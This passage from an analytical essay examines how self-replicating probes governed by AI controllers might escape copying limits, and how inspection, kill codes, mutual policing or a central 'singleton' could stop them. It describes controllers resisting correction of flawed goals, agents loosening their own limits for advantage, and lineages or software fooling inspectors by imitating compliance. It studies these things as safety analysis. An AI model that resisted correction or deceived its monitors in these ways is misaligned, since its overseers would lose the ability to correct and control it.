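The same reasoning underlies the multi-stage theory of cancer. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll noted that death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age. They explained this by supposing that a cell becomes cancerous only after about seven changes. Cells pass these changes to their descendants, so the number of cells that need just one more keeps growing. The risk rises with the sixth power of time if seven changes are needed, but only in proportion to time if two are needed.

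Suppose that in a settled Galaxy of 10¹¹ probes, the goal and the inspection each fail once in a billion copies. If the failures had to coincide, there would be one escape every ten million generations, or 10 billion years. If broken inspection routines persist and accumulate, the first escape would come after about 4,500 generations, or 4.5 million years.

The first escape happens sooner if selection favours the first failure. If the time saved by skipping inspection makes a probe 1 per cent fitter, the number of probes without inspection grows exponentially and the escape happens after about 700 generations.

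Designers can restore most of the original protection by having each new probe compare its inspection routine with a stored original and repair any difference. A broken routine then lasts for about one generation, so escape again requires the two failures to happen at nearly the same time. The comparison routine could break too, but escape would then take three failures. In the settled Galaxy, requiring a third inherited failure at the same rate would postpone the first escape from about 4,500 generations to several hundred thousand.

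A controller that wants the limit kept is especially useful at this point. A plain copying mechanism has no goal that would lead it to check whether its inspection still works, but a controller whose goal covers its descendants would have reason to test the inspection routine and repair it before anything went wrong.

### Flaws that every copy shares

The calculations above assume that copies fail independently. But faithful copying guarantees that if the original design has a flaw, every copy has it too. If there is a probability *q* that the design contains a flaw that will eventually release the probes from their limit, the chance that no lineage escapes is about

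(1 − *q*) × e^(−N*u*).

With *q* at 1 per cent and 10¹¹ copies, the chance is about 90 per cent when *u* is 10⁻¹² and about 99 per cent when *u* is 10⁻¹⁵. Reducing *u* further, even to zero, would not raise the chance above 99 per cent, because the 1 per cent risk from *q* would remain.

Such a flaw may go unnoticed at first. Suppose that one system in 1,000 has two widely separated stars, which makes a cap per star system ambiguous, and that every controller reads the cap too generously there. Tests near home might never reveal the problem. If the probes in those systems passed on the generous reading and gained a 10 per cent advantage from it elsewhere, their descendants would be as common as limit-keepers after about 72 generations.

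Stored originals and majority votes give no protection against this, because every voter has the same flaw. Repairs from home would be slow to arrive, and the controller might refuse them. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal, because the correction would make things worse as judged by its present goal. This resistance to changing goals keeps *u* low, but it also makes a shared flaw permanent.

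Engineers often guard against common flaws by using several independent designs, but among self-replicating probes this can backfire. If ten lineages have separately designed controllers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 90 per cent, and one unsound lineage is enough for selection to act on. Using several designs makes it less likely that every lineage will fail, but more likely that at least one will. It helps only if the sound lineages can restrain the others.

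Variety inside each probe has the opposite effect. If two differently designed inspectors must both approve a copy, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing the flaw, the chance that both contain it is only 1 in 10,000, provided the flaws arise independently. It is therefore sensible to use a single probe design that contains several designs of inspector.

### Changes the controller approves of

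The escape rate also leaves out cases in which a controller weakens its limit because its present goals favour doing so. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that would account for most such changes: the agent expects that adopting new goals will serve its old ones better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals.

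A probe could meet all three. Suppose a controller values its star system at 30, and defending the system against a neighbour would take five copies beyond its quota, each carrying a penalty of 8. The penalties would total 40, so the controller would rather lose the system, and a neighbour that can read its goals knows this. If the chance of attack is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 15. Now suppose the controller visibly removes the penalty for copies made in self-defence, and the chance of attack falls to 10 per cent. The expected loss by its original goals is then a tenth of 40, or 4, so it should make the change.

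A parent's inspection would not flag this change, because the parent made it deliberately. Its copies would inherit a quota with an exception for self-defence, and lineages that interpreted self-defence more loosely would leave more descendants. Their controllers would still believe they were keeping the limit.

Miller and colleagues expect the size of these changes to depend on the agent's surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everything around it has no need to change its goals. One with a few powerful neighbours will change them somewhat. They expect an agent among many near-equals, where doing slightly worse than the others means not surviving, to give up almost all of its original goals for ones that help it survive.

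The extreme case seems unlikely for most probes. Neighbours light years apart would find it hard to inspect each other's controllers, so a change of goals might not earn their trust. If settled systems are as easy to defend as Hanson assumes, few probes would live at the edge of survival. A crowded interior where neighbours could conquer one another would come much closer to the extreme case. A controller that valued the quota purely as a rule for its own conduct would also resist, since no advantage elsewhere could make up for a breach, but it would have no reason to inspect its offspring.

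### The conditions for prevention

Holding the limit as a goal can prevent escape, rather than only delay it, if the probes make far fewer than 1/*u* copies in their entire history, where *u* includes inherited failures of inspection. Their shared design must also have no flaw that would release them all, and they must not meet circumstances in which their own goals favour a weaker limit. A single expansion through the Galaxy by accurately copied probes that rarely modify themselves could plausibly meet the first condition, but a population that replaces itself for a billion years would be much less likely to. The other two conditions cannot be established by calculating from the error rate.

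When any of these conditions fails, the outcome depends on *r*. If limit-ignorers are fitter, they take over after a delay that grows with the logarithm of 1/*u*. If they have no advantage, because the limit never stops a copy that a probe would otherwise make, escapes still accumulate, but with *u* at 10⁻⁶ it takes about 700,000 generations for them to reach half the population. If they are less fit than limit-keepers, the formula gives a ceiling instead of a takeover. The ratio settles at

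*u*/(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.9 and *u* at 10⁻⁶, limit-ignorers never exceed about one in 100,000, however long the population lasts.

In this last case, a modest escape rate is good enough, and neither perfect copying nor a finite Galaxy is needed. But a controller cannot bring this case about by obeying its own limit. Tomasik quotes Hanson's view that designers might protect an AI's values by storing them redundantly in small modules insulated from the rest of the system, but that the values of such AIs "should still drift due to influence drift and competition". Protecting the goal inside each probe lowers *u*, but only a shortage of material or the action of other probes can reduce the number of copies that limit-ignorers make.

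## Lineages that police one another

A controller that keeps its own probes within a copying limit does not affect how many copies a limit-ignoring lineage makes at the next star. But when the two lineages meet, each can reduce the number of copies the other leaves. Limit-ignoring probes could dismantle their limit-keeping relatives for metal, and limit-keeping probes could destroy limit-ignoring colonies.

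### Probes that prey on their ancestors

A working probe contains refined metal and finished parts, so taking one apart may take less energy than mining an asteroid. Some astronomers have suggested that mutated probes would therefore prey on the others and reduce their numbers, which would explain why nobody has seen any. Forgan (2019) tested this idea in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* by simulating predator and prey probes travelling between neighbouring stars in a network of 500.

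At each star, the numbers follow a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as rabbits and foxes. Let *x* be the number of prey in thousands, *y* the number of predators in thousands, and *t* the time in millions of years. With Forgan's standard values, and leaving out travel, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = 0.6*x*(1 − *x*/20) − 1.333*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = *xy* − *y*.

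Prey multiply on their own until they approach the 20,000 that a star can support, and they die when they meet predators. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, and otherwise die off. The two populations rise and fall at first, then settle where both rates of change are zero, at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.43, or 1,000 prey and about 430 predators.

The whole network behaved in much the same way. When very few probes travelled between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle down. When stars differed in how fast prey could grow or how many prey they could support, the populations kept fluctuating, but the prey still survived in large numbers. Forgan concluded that predators do not explain the absence of probes. The same result implies that a lineage that hunted limit-keepers would reduce their numbers without eliminating them.

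However, Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits. A mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, add a term for this. Their equations are

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − B*x*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + A*y* + B*x*,

where *x* now counts the ancestors and *y* the predators that descend from them.

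| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Rate at which ancestors copy themselves | 1 |
| β | Rate at which each predator removes ancestors | 0.5 |
| B | Rate at which ancestors mutate into predators | 0.01 |
| δ | Rate at which predators turn ancestors into new predators | 0.1 |
| γ | Rate at which predators break down | 0.2 |
| A | Rate at which predators copy themselves from other material | 0.95 |

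If both populations start at 300, the ancestors soon die out and the predators grow exponentially. With *y* predators, the ancestors' growth rate per probe is α − B − β*y*, or 0.99 − 0.5*y*, which is negative when *y* is more than about two. The predators grow at A − γ, or 0.75, even when no ancestors are left to consume.

Alone, the predators would grow more slowly than the ancestors (0.75 against 0.99), but they win because they lower the ancestors' growth rate. In the earlier arithmetic, limit-ignorers did not affect *m*, the fitness of limit-keepers. A limit-ignoring lineage that preys on limit-keepers can reduce *m* instead of raising *M*, so it can take over without copying faster. The result does not depend on repeated mutation, because a single mutation has the same effect when B is zero.

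Chen and colleagues' model probably overstates how quickly this would happen. It contains no stars or distances, so every predator can reach every ancestor, which is why two predators are enough. If Forgan's network included their extra term, ancestors would presumably vanish from each star soon after predators arrived and survive longest at stars predators had not reached. Both models also assume that predators can overpower the probes they meet. Hanson's argument about the resources needed for interstellar conquest makes that doubtful except within a single system.

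### The argument against a self-destruct code

A designer might try to prevent this by giving every probe a "kill" code that makes a new probe stop gathering material or shut down if it differs from the original design by more than a set margin. Cells do something similar when they destroy themselves after DNA damage they cannot repair. Wiley's proposal that a child probe shut down when its checksum does not match follows the same principle.

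Chen and colleagues advise against a kill code because it links the system that recognises relatives to the one that gathers material. A single mutation would then be more likely to damage both, and could produce a predator that no longer recognises its ancestors and can feed only on them (A = 0 in the equations). The ancestors would then survive, with both populations cycling or settling at a fixed level, and the total number of probes would stop growing exponentially. If designers keep the two systems separate, a predator can still mine, so it replaces its ancestors and keeps spreading. Chen and colleagues prefer this outcome because they assume that self-replicating probes are meant to replicate.

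A designer who wants a replication limit should prefer the outcome Chen and colleagues warn against, because it keeps the ancestors alive and the total number of probes bounded. The fault that worries them is then useful, because a probe that has stopped recognising its relatives can no longer live on asteroids alone. Even a partly effective kill code may be enough. If it makes predators break down faster, raising γ from 0.2 to 1.2 while A stays at 0.95, the ancestors no longer die out. Because γ now exceeds A, the equations have a stable state with about six ancestors for every five predators.

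The ancestors recover in this model because they multiply whenever predators become scarce. Limit-keepers could do the same under a cap per star system, since losses would bring them below the cap and allow new copies. Under a quota of one copy per probe, they could never make up a loss, and even a poorly adapted predator would eventually eliminate them. Designers who expect predators therefore have a reason to prefer caps to strict quotas.

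A mutation can also disable the kill code, just as it can disable a checksum, and the code then cannot stop that lineage.

### How much policing is enough

Limit-keepers would be doing something close to predation if they destroyed the colonies of limit-ignorers, except that they would choose their targets. Suppose that in each generation they destroy a fraction *q* of limit-ignoring colonies before those colonies reproduce, and that the effort costs them a fraction *c* of their own successful copies. The share of limit-ignorers falls if

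*M*(1 − *q*) < *m*(1 − *c*),

which means that *q* must be greater than 1 − *m*(1 − *c*)/*M*. The middle row of the table uses the telescope-builder with a quota of 20 launches, whose limit cost it about a third of its copies.

| *m* | *M* | Needed *q* if policing is free | If *c* is 5% | If *c* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | 92% |

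The strictness of the limit largely determines how much policing it needs. If limit-keepers leave two copies each and limit-ignorers leave 2.2, destroying one limit-ignoring colony in ten is enough, provided that policing costs almost nothing. If limit-keepers only replace themselves while limit-ignorers leave ten copies each, the police have to destroy more than nine colonies in ten each generation. Cost matters most when the limit is loose. A cost of 20 per cent triples the policing needed in the first case but hardly changes it in the second.

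Policing above the threshold does not have to catch every escape. With *m* at 2, *M* at 2.2, *q* at 20 per cent and *c* at 5 per cent, limit-ignorers are about 7 per cent less fit than limit-keepers. If one copy in a million escapes its limit, limit-ignorers never exceed about one in 74,000 of the population.

The condition treats *q* as constant, but a limit-ignoring colony is in more danger when more of its neighbours police. Suppose its chance of destruction is 50 per cent when all its neighbours police, and proportionally lower when fewer do. With a cost of 5 per cent, *q* reaches the necessary 14 per cent only if at least 27 per cent of the neighbours are police. Police that keep limit-ignorers rare in one region would therefore lose another where limit-ignorers had become the majority first.

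Limit-ignorers can also retaliate. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, a study of punishment in games with a shared fund, cites work by Rand and Nowak that allowed every kind of player to punish every other kind. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection often favoured punishing those who cooperated. If each kind of probe destroyed a fifth of the other's colonies, the losses would cancel out and limit-ignorers would keep their original advantage.

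### Limit-keepers that leave policing to others

A lineage that obeys its quota but never polices benefits from its neighbours' policing and avoids the fitness loss *c*. If *c* is 5 per cent, it is about 5.3 per cent fitter than lineages that police, so it would grow from one in a million to parity with them in about 270 generations. Under the earlier assumption about neighbours, *q* falls as fewer colonies police. After about 300 generations fewer than 18 per cent of the colonies would police, and limit-ignorers would outgrow even the limit-keepers that do not police.

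Willingness to police other lineages has the same problem as willingness to obey copying limits. Policing uses resources that could have gone into copies, so selection favours controllers that value it slightly less. The process is slow when policing takes few resources. If policing reduced copying by 1 per cent, controllers that valued it less would take about 1,375 generations to become as common as the rest. That is many more than the 37 doublings that could fill the Galaxy, but in a settled Galaxy it would take only about 1.4 million years.

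The usual proposal is to punish shirkers, the lineages that keep the limit but do not police. The threshold for this is low because shirkers' only advantage is the growth that police give up. If that loss, *c*, is 5 per cent, police need to destroy just over 5 per cent of shirkers per generation. Some lineages could then grow slightly faster by policing limit-ignorers but not shirkers. If punishing shirkers reduces growth by 0.2 per cent, these lineages would need about 6,900 generations to go from one in a million to parity. Each further level of enforcement reduces growth by less and so takes longer to decay. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* finds that punishing both groups together can solve both problems, and that there is a best balance between the two punishments.

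Shirkers are harder to detect, however. A colony that ignores the copying limit has too many probes, but a colony that shirks punishment looks like any other until it fails to act against an offender beside it. The same study found that network structure can hinder the evolution of punishment, which is a bad sign for policing among probes that would interact almost entirely with the nearest few stars.

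The value of *c* also depends on when the police spend their resources. Researchers distinguish peer punishers, who spend resources when they punish someone, from pool punishers, who contribute to a fund in advance. Neighbours that attack only when they see a breach would resemble peer punishers, and a standing fleet of inspectors would resemble pool punishers. Because offenders are rare when policing works, peer policing could use very few resources, but a lineage that never had to fight might lose the ability without anyone noticing.

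Police could even profit by using the wreckage of the colonies they destroyed. But a limit-keeper already at its quota could not turn the metal into copies, so it would gain nothing unless its designers let police exceed the quota. Lineages that interpreted that exception loosely would have more descendants and a motive to treat innocent lineages as offenders. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) analyses the corresponding problem among people, where anyone strong enough to punish cheats is also strong enough to rob their clients. It shows that enforcers can restrain one another if reputations are public and enforcers sanction colleagues who let offenders go, but reputations shared between stars would be years or centuries out of date.

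### Pursuit at a distance

Suppose a probe lands at a star 10 light-years from the nearest police and breaks its copying limit immediately. At best, the police see this after 10 years and send a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, which arrives in year 110. If the colony grows like the one in the earlier example, doubling every 20 years and launching its seeds after 100 years, the police would find about 45 probes, and the seeds would have left a decade earlier. Only police within about 9 light-years could arrive before the launch, or within 33 light-years if their ships travelled at half the speed of light.

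The best case for policing is also unlikely, because a third copy made where the quota allows two would not be visible from another star. The first sign of a breach might be the launch of that copy.

Police pursuing a lineage at the frontier have to catch up with it as it advances. In the example based on Hanson's model, seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, but the frontier advances at half that speed because each colony spends a century building. Police that stop to build in the same way advance at the same average speed and never catch up. Police that fly without stopping gain on the frontier at 5 per cent of the speed of light. If they start 10 light-years behind, the news takes 10 years to reach them, and they then need to fly 21 light-years over 210 years to catch up. In that example, only one seed in 100 survived a flight of 10 light-years. At the same risk per light-year, about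 one police ship in 16,000 would survive the 21 light-year flight. Police that start 50 light-years behind would have to fly 105 light-years, and their chance of surviving would be about one in a thousand billion billion.

A warning travels at the speed of light, so limit-keepers on either side of the fugitives could hear of them and attack the edges of their territory. The limit-keepers could not reach fugitives in the middle of the sector, who would go on settling empty stars.

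Designers could instead have probes police each other as they spread, for example by forbidding any probe to copy itself until a second one has arrived to watch it. In Hanson's setting, a colony would need about 200 launches for two probes to arrive, which would take 150 years of growth instead of 100. The frontier would then advance at 4 per cent of the speed of light instead of 5, so a lineage that stopped waiting for the second probe would spread 25 per cent faster than those that complied.

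Within a star system these difficulties mostly disappear. Signals take hours, ships take months or years, and probes that share a system can count one another. Policing is therefore best suited to enforcing a cap per star system, and it works best where several independent probes are already present and worst where a newly arrived probe is alone.

Much also depends on whether colonies can defend themselves. If Hanson is right that taking a developed system uses more resources than the system is worth, that difficulty protects limit-keepers from conquest and limit-ignorers from policing. Police can accept a net loss of resources, but they still have to win, and an attack that uses up more than it destroys makes *c* large. The fraction *q* would then be high only for colonies too young to resist. If developed systems are easy to destroy, both policing and predation by limit-ignorers are feasible.

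### Policing in insect colonies

Policing of this kind exists in nature. Workers in many species of ant, bee and wasp cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays eggs spends time on her own sons that she could have spent on the colony, much as a probe that ignores copying limits makes copies at the expense of the others. Other workers or the queen often eat these eggs.

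*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, all with a single queen per colony (*Scientists study insect 'egg police'*, 2006). Fewer workers laid eggs in the species where worker-laid eggs were killed more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that enforcement, more than voluntary restraint, explains why workers do not reproduce.

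Their result gives some support to the threshold. When policing is effective, workers waste effort by laying eggs that will be removed, so selection favours workers that do not lay. Among probes, if *q* stayed above the threshold for long enough, selection would favour controllers that kept within the copying limit. Even a lineage that had stopped valuing the limit would do best by keeping to it while the policing lasted.

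Biologists have offered two reasons why workers police, which *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* calls the relatedness hypothesis and the efficiency hypothesis. Under the relatedness hypothesis, when a queen mates with many males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she favours her own genes by eating the workers' eggs. Under the efficiency hypothesis, workers may also police because workers' egg-laying makes the colony less productive. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that efficiency matters and that relatedness alone does not explain the pattern.

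Both reasons would apply at least partly to probes. Expansion along a frontier leaves close relatives at neighbouring stars, so a colony that polices mostly protects probes that also police, which reduces the advantage of shirking. Efficiency applies within a system, where probes that ignore copying limits would use up material that the others need. It applies much less between systems, because a colony loses little when a star 10 light-years away fills up with probes, until those probes come to take the colony's material.

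Policing does not always evolve or succeed in insects. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* found that workers produce most of the males in that species. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* police eggs only once the colony is large. They leave worker-laid eggs alone in young colonies, although relatedness is the same and worker reproduction does the most harm at that stage. Workers in young colonies seem not to lay eggs anyway. A newly settled star would have the same gap in enforcement, but with no such assurance that its probes would limit their copying.

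Some honeybee workers evade policing. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare "anarchistic" honeybees whose workers lay eggs with chemical marks like the queen's. Workers of the Cape honeybee imitate several of a queen's secretions. They enter the colonies of another subspecies, whose workers treat them as queens, and produce daughters without mating. Limit-keepers would face a similar threat from a self-copying lineage that passes inspection by imitating what the inspectors look for.

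Insects that police one another can also achieve high values of *q* and low values of *c* much more easily than probes could between stars. The eggs lie in one nest, a worker can reach them in seconds, and eating one returns some of the food that went into it.

### A single order over all lineages

Policing among equals depends on each lineage continuing to do its share. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a more centralised arrangement, a "singleton", which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world state, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In an earlier mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) noted that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that it is incompatible with Hanson's race to burn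 up the cosmic commons because the race would be wasteful overall.

A singleton could stop the race, and Bostrom also suggests that it could reshape a population's "fitness function" so that evolution did not lead to a terrible outcome. For probes, this means setting *m* and *M*. An authority that controlled every launch could refuse material to lineages that ignore copying limits, much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce.

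Bostrom's most relevant example of a singleton has no ruler. He imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favor others who follow it. If enough agents accept the code and can monitor compliance well enough, it becomes in everyone's interest to adopt it. Limit-keepers that policed offenders and shirkers alike would have such a code, so their mutual policing could produce a singleton.

Stopping evolution, the only escape from evolved values that Hanson offers, would also need something like a singleton. In *On Evolved Values*, he says it would take a strong government over the whole civilisation.

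Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is less sure that only a government would work. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture, which left early farmers worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers but spread because farming societies were larger and won their fights over land. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. For probes, these would be a singleton, mutual policing, and systems that nobody can conquer.

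Assadi turns this into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

He does not estimate the three probabilities. If they were 50, 70 and 60 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. Getting it below 1 per cent would require about 80 per cent confidence in each safeguard in turn.

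A defensive advantage would give probes narrower protection than Assadi's other two conditions. He compares it to the remoteness of the Andaman Islands, whose people could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships to reach them. A limit-keeping lineage in an unconquerable system could likewise keep its limit, but it could do nothing about the limit-ignorers that had settled everywhere else.

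As an example of coordination, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s agreed on a fixed number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, without help from the state. This was effectively a replication limit, and it worked among people who saw each other's boats every day.

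*AGI and Lock-in* describes how a "dominant institution" with unchallenged economic and military power could stay in control by assigning a loyal AI to watch every person and every AI it did not trust. The essay estimates that this would take only a small part of the institution's resources. The institution would have to control weapons able to threaten it and, unless it had already settled all the space within reach, any attempt to leave its territory, since those who got away could build a rival power. The essay adds that a watcher may not understand a much more capable suspect, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. Among probes, that would mean forbidding controllers to improve themselves faster than the inspectors could follow.

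Distance would limit a central authority. A report from the rim of the Galaxy and the centre's reply would each take about 50,000 years. In those 100,000 years, or 100 generations, a 10 per cent copying advantage per generation would increase the ratio of probes that ignore the copying limit to probes that obey it about 14,000-fold. The centre would therefore have to decide everything in advance and leave enforcement to local police. The essay accepts this for colonies out of contact with one another. Each would keep to its original values without supervision, and any two that met later would settle their differences by a procedure both had carried from the start.

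### Drift among the police

Local police are copies too, so their goals can drift. To guard against this, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a hierarchy in which systems that have learned and changed little supervise those that have learned and changed more. Testing a suspect might expose the testers to whatever corrupted it, but even if only a few of them noticed and raised the alarm, the institution could reset every system involved. This requires several testers in one place, so it would not work at a star with a single police probe.

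Police that let through whatever looked compliant would, like Harris's human evaluators, favour probes that were good at looking compliant, as the Cape honeybee is. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert judges but cheated. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. Police and suspects who shared the design of their inspection software would face the same risk, and a self-modifying controller could deliberately look for such tricks.

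Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton might be bad from the start. If one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, take in its refugees or provide an example of something better, but a singleton has no neighbours. A singleton that polices replication could enforce the wrong limit, or use its police powers to multiply its own probes.

The writers disagree about how long such an order would last. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that, leaving aliens aside, a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Assadi points out that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government which broke up after a million years would have lasted only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. The difference matters because a takeover at *s* = 0.1 needs only about 145,000 years, so a long peace followed by a short lapse could have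 the same outcome as no peace.

### Rivals from outside

Bostrom's definition of a singleton excludes any order with independent colonies or alien civilisations within reach, because it could not prevent threats from them. Hanson thinks a government that stopped evolution would succeed only until it met expanding aliens. He also expects a civilisation that froze itself in place would risk "rot", a decline compared with what it could have been, and so would be in poor condition when it met them. A policing order would be at a particular disadvantage, because it would have used some of its resources for restraint while its rivals used theirs to expand.

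*AGI and Lock-in* treats aliens as the main exception to its argument but cites models in which contact is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off each cluster of galaxies from the rest, so an order that controlled its cluster by then would never meet an outsider again.

Probes would probably meet a different kind of outsider much sooner: a lineage descended from the builders' own probes that escaped its limit before the police were in place, or at a part of the frontier they had not reached. If the builders launched their first probes 10,000 years before they set up an effective order, and the frontier advanced at 5 per cent of the speed of light, the probes would have had time to spread 500 light-years in every direction. That sphere contains about two million stars, and the order would have to search all of them while the frontier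 kept moving away.
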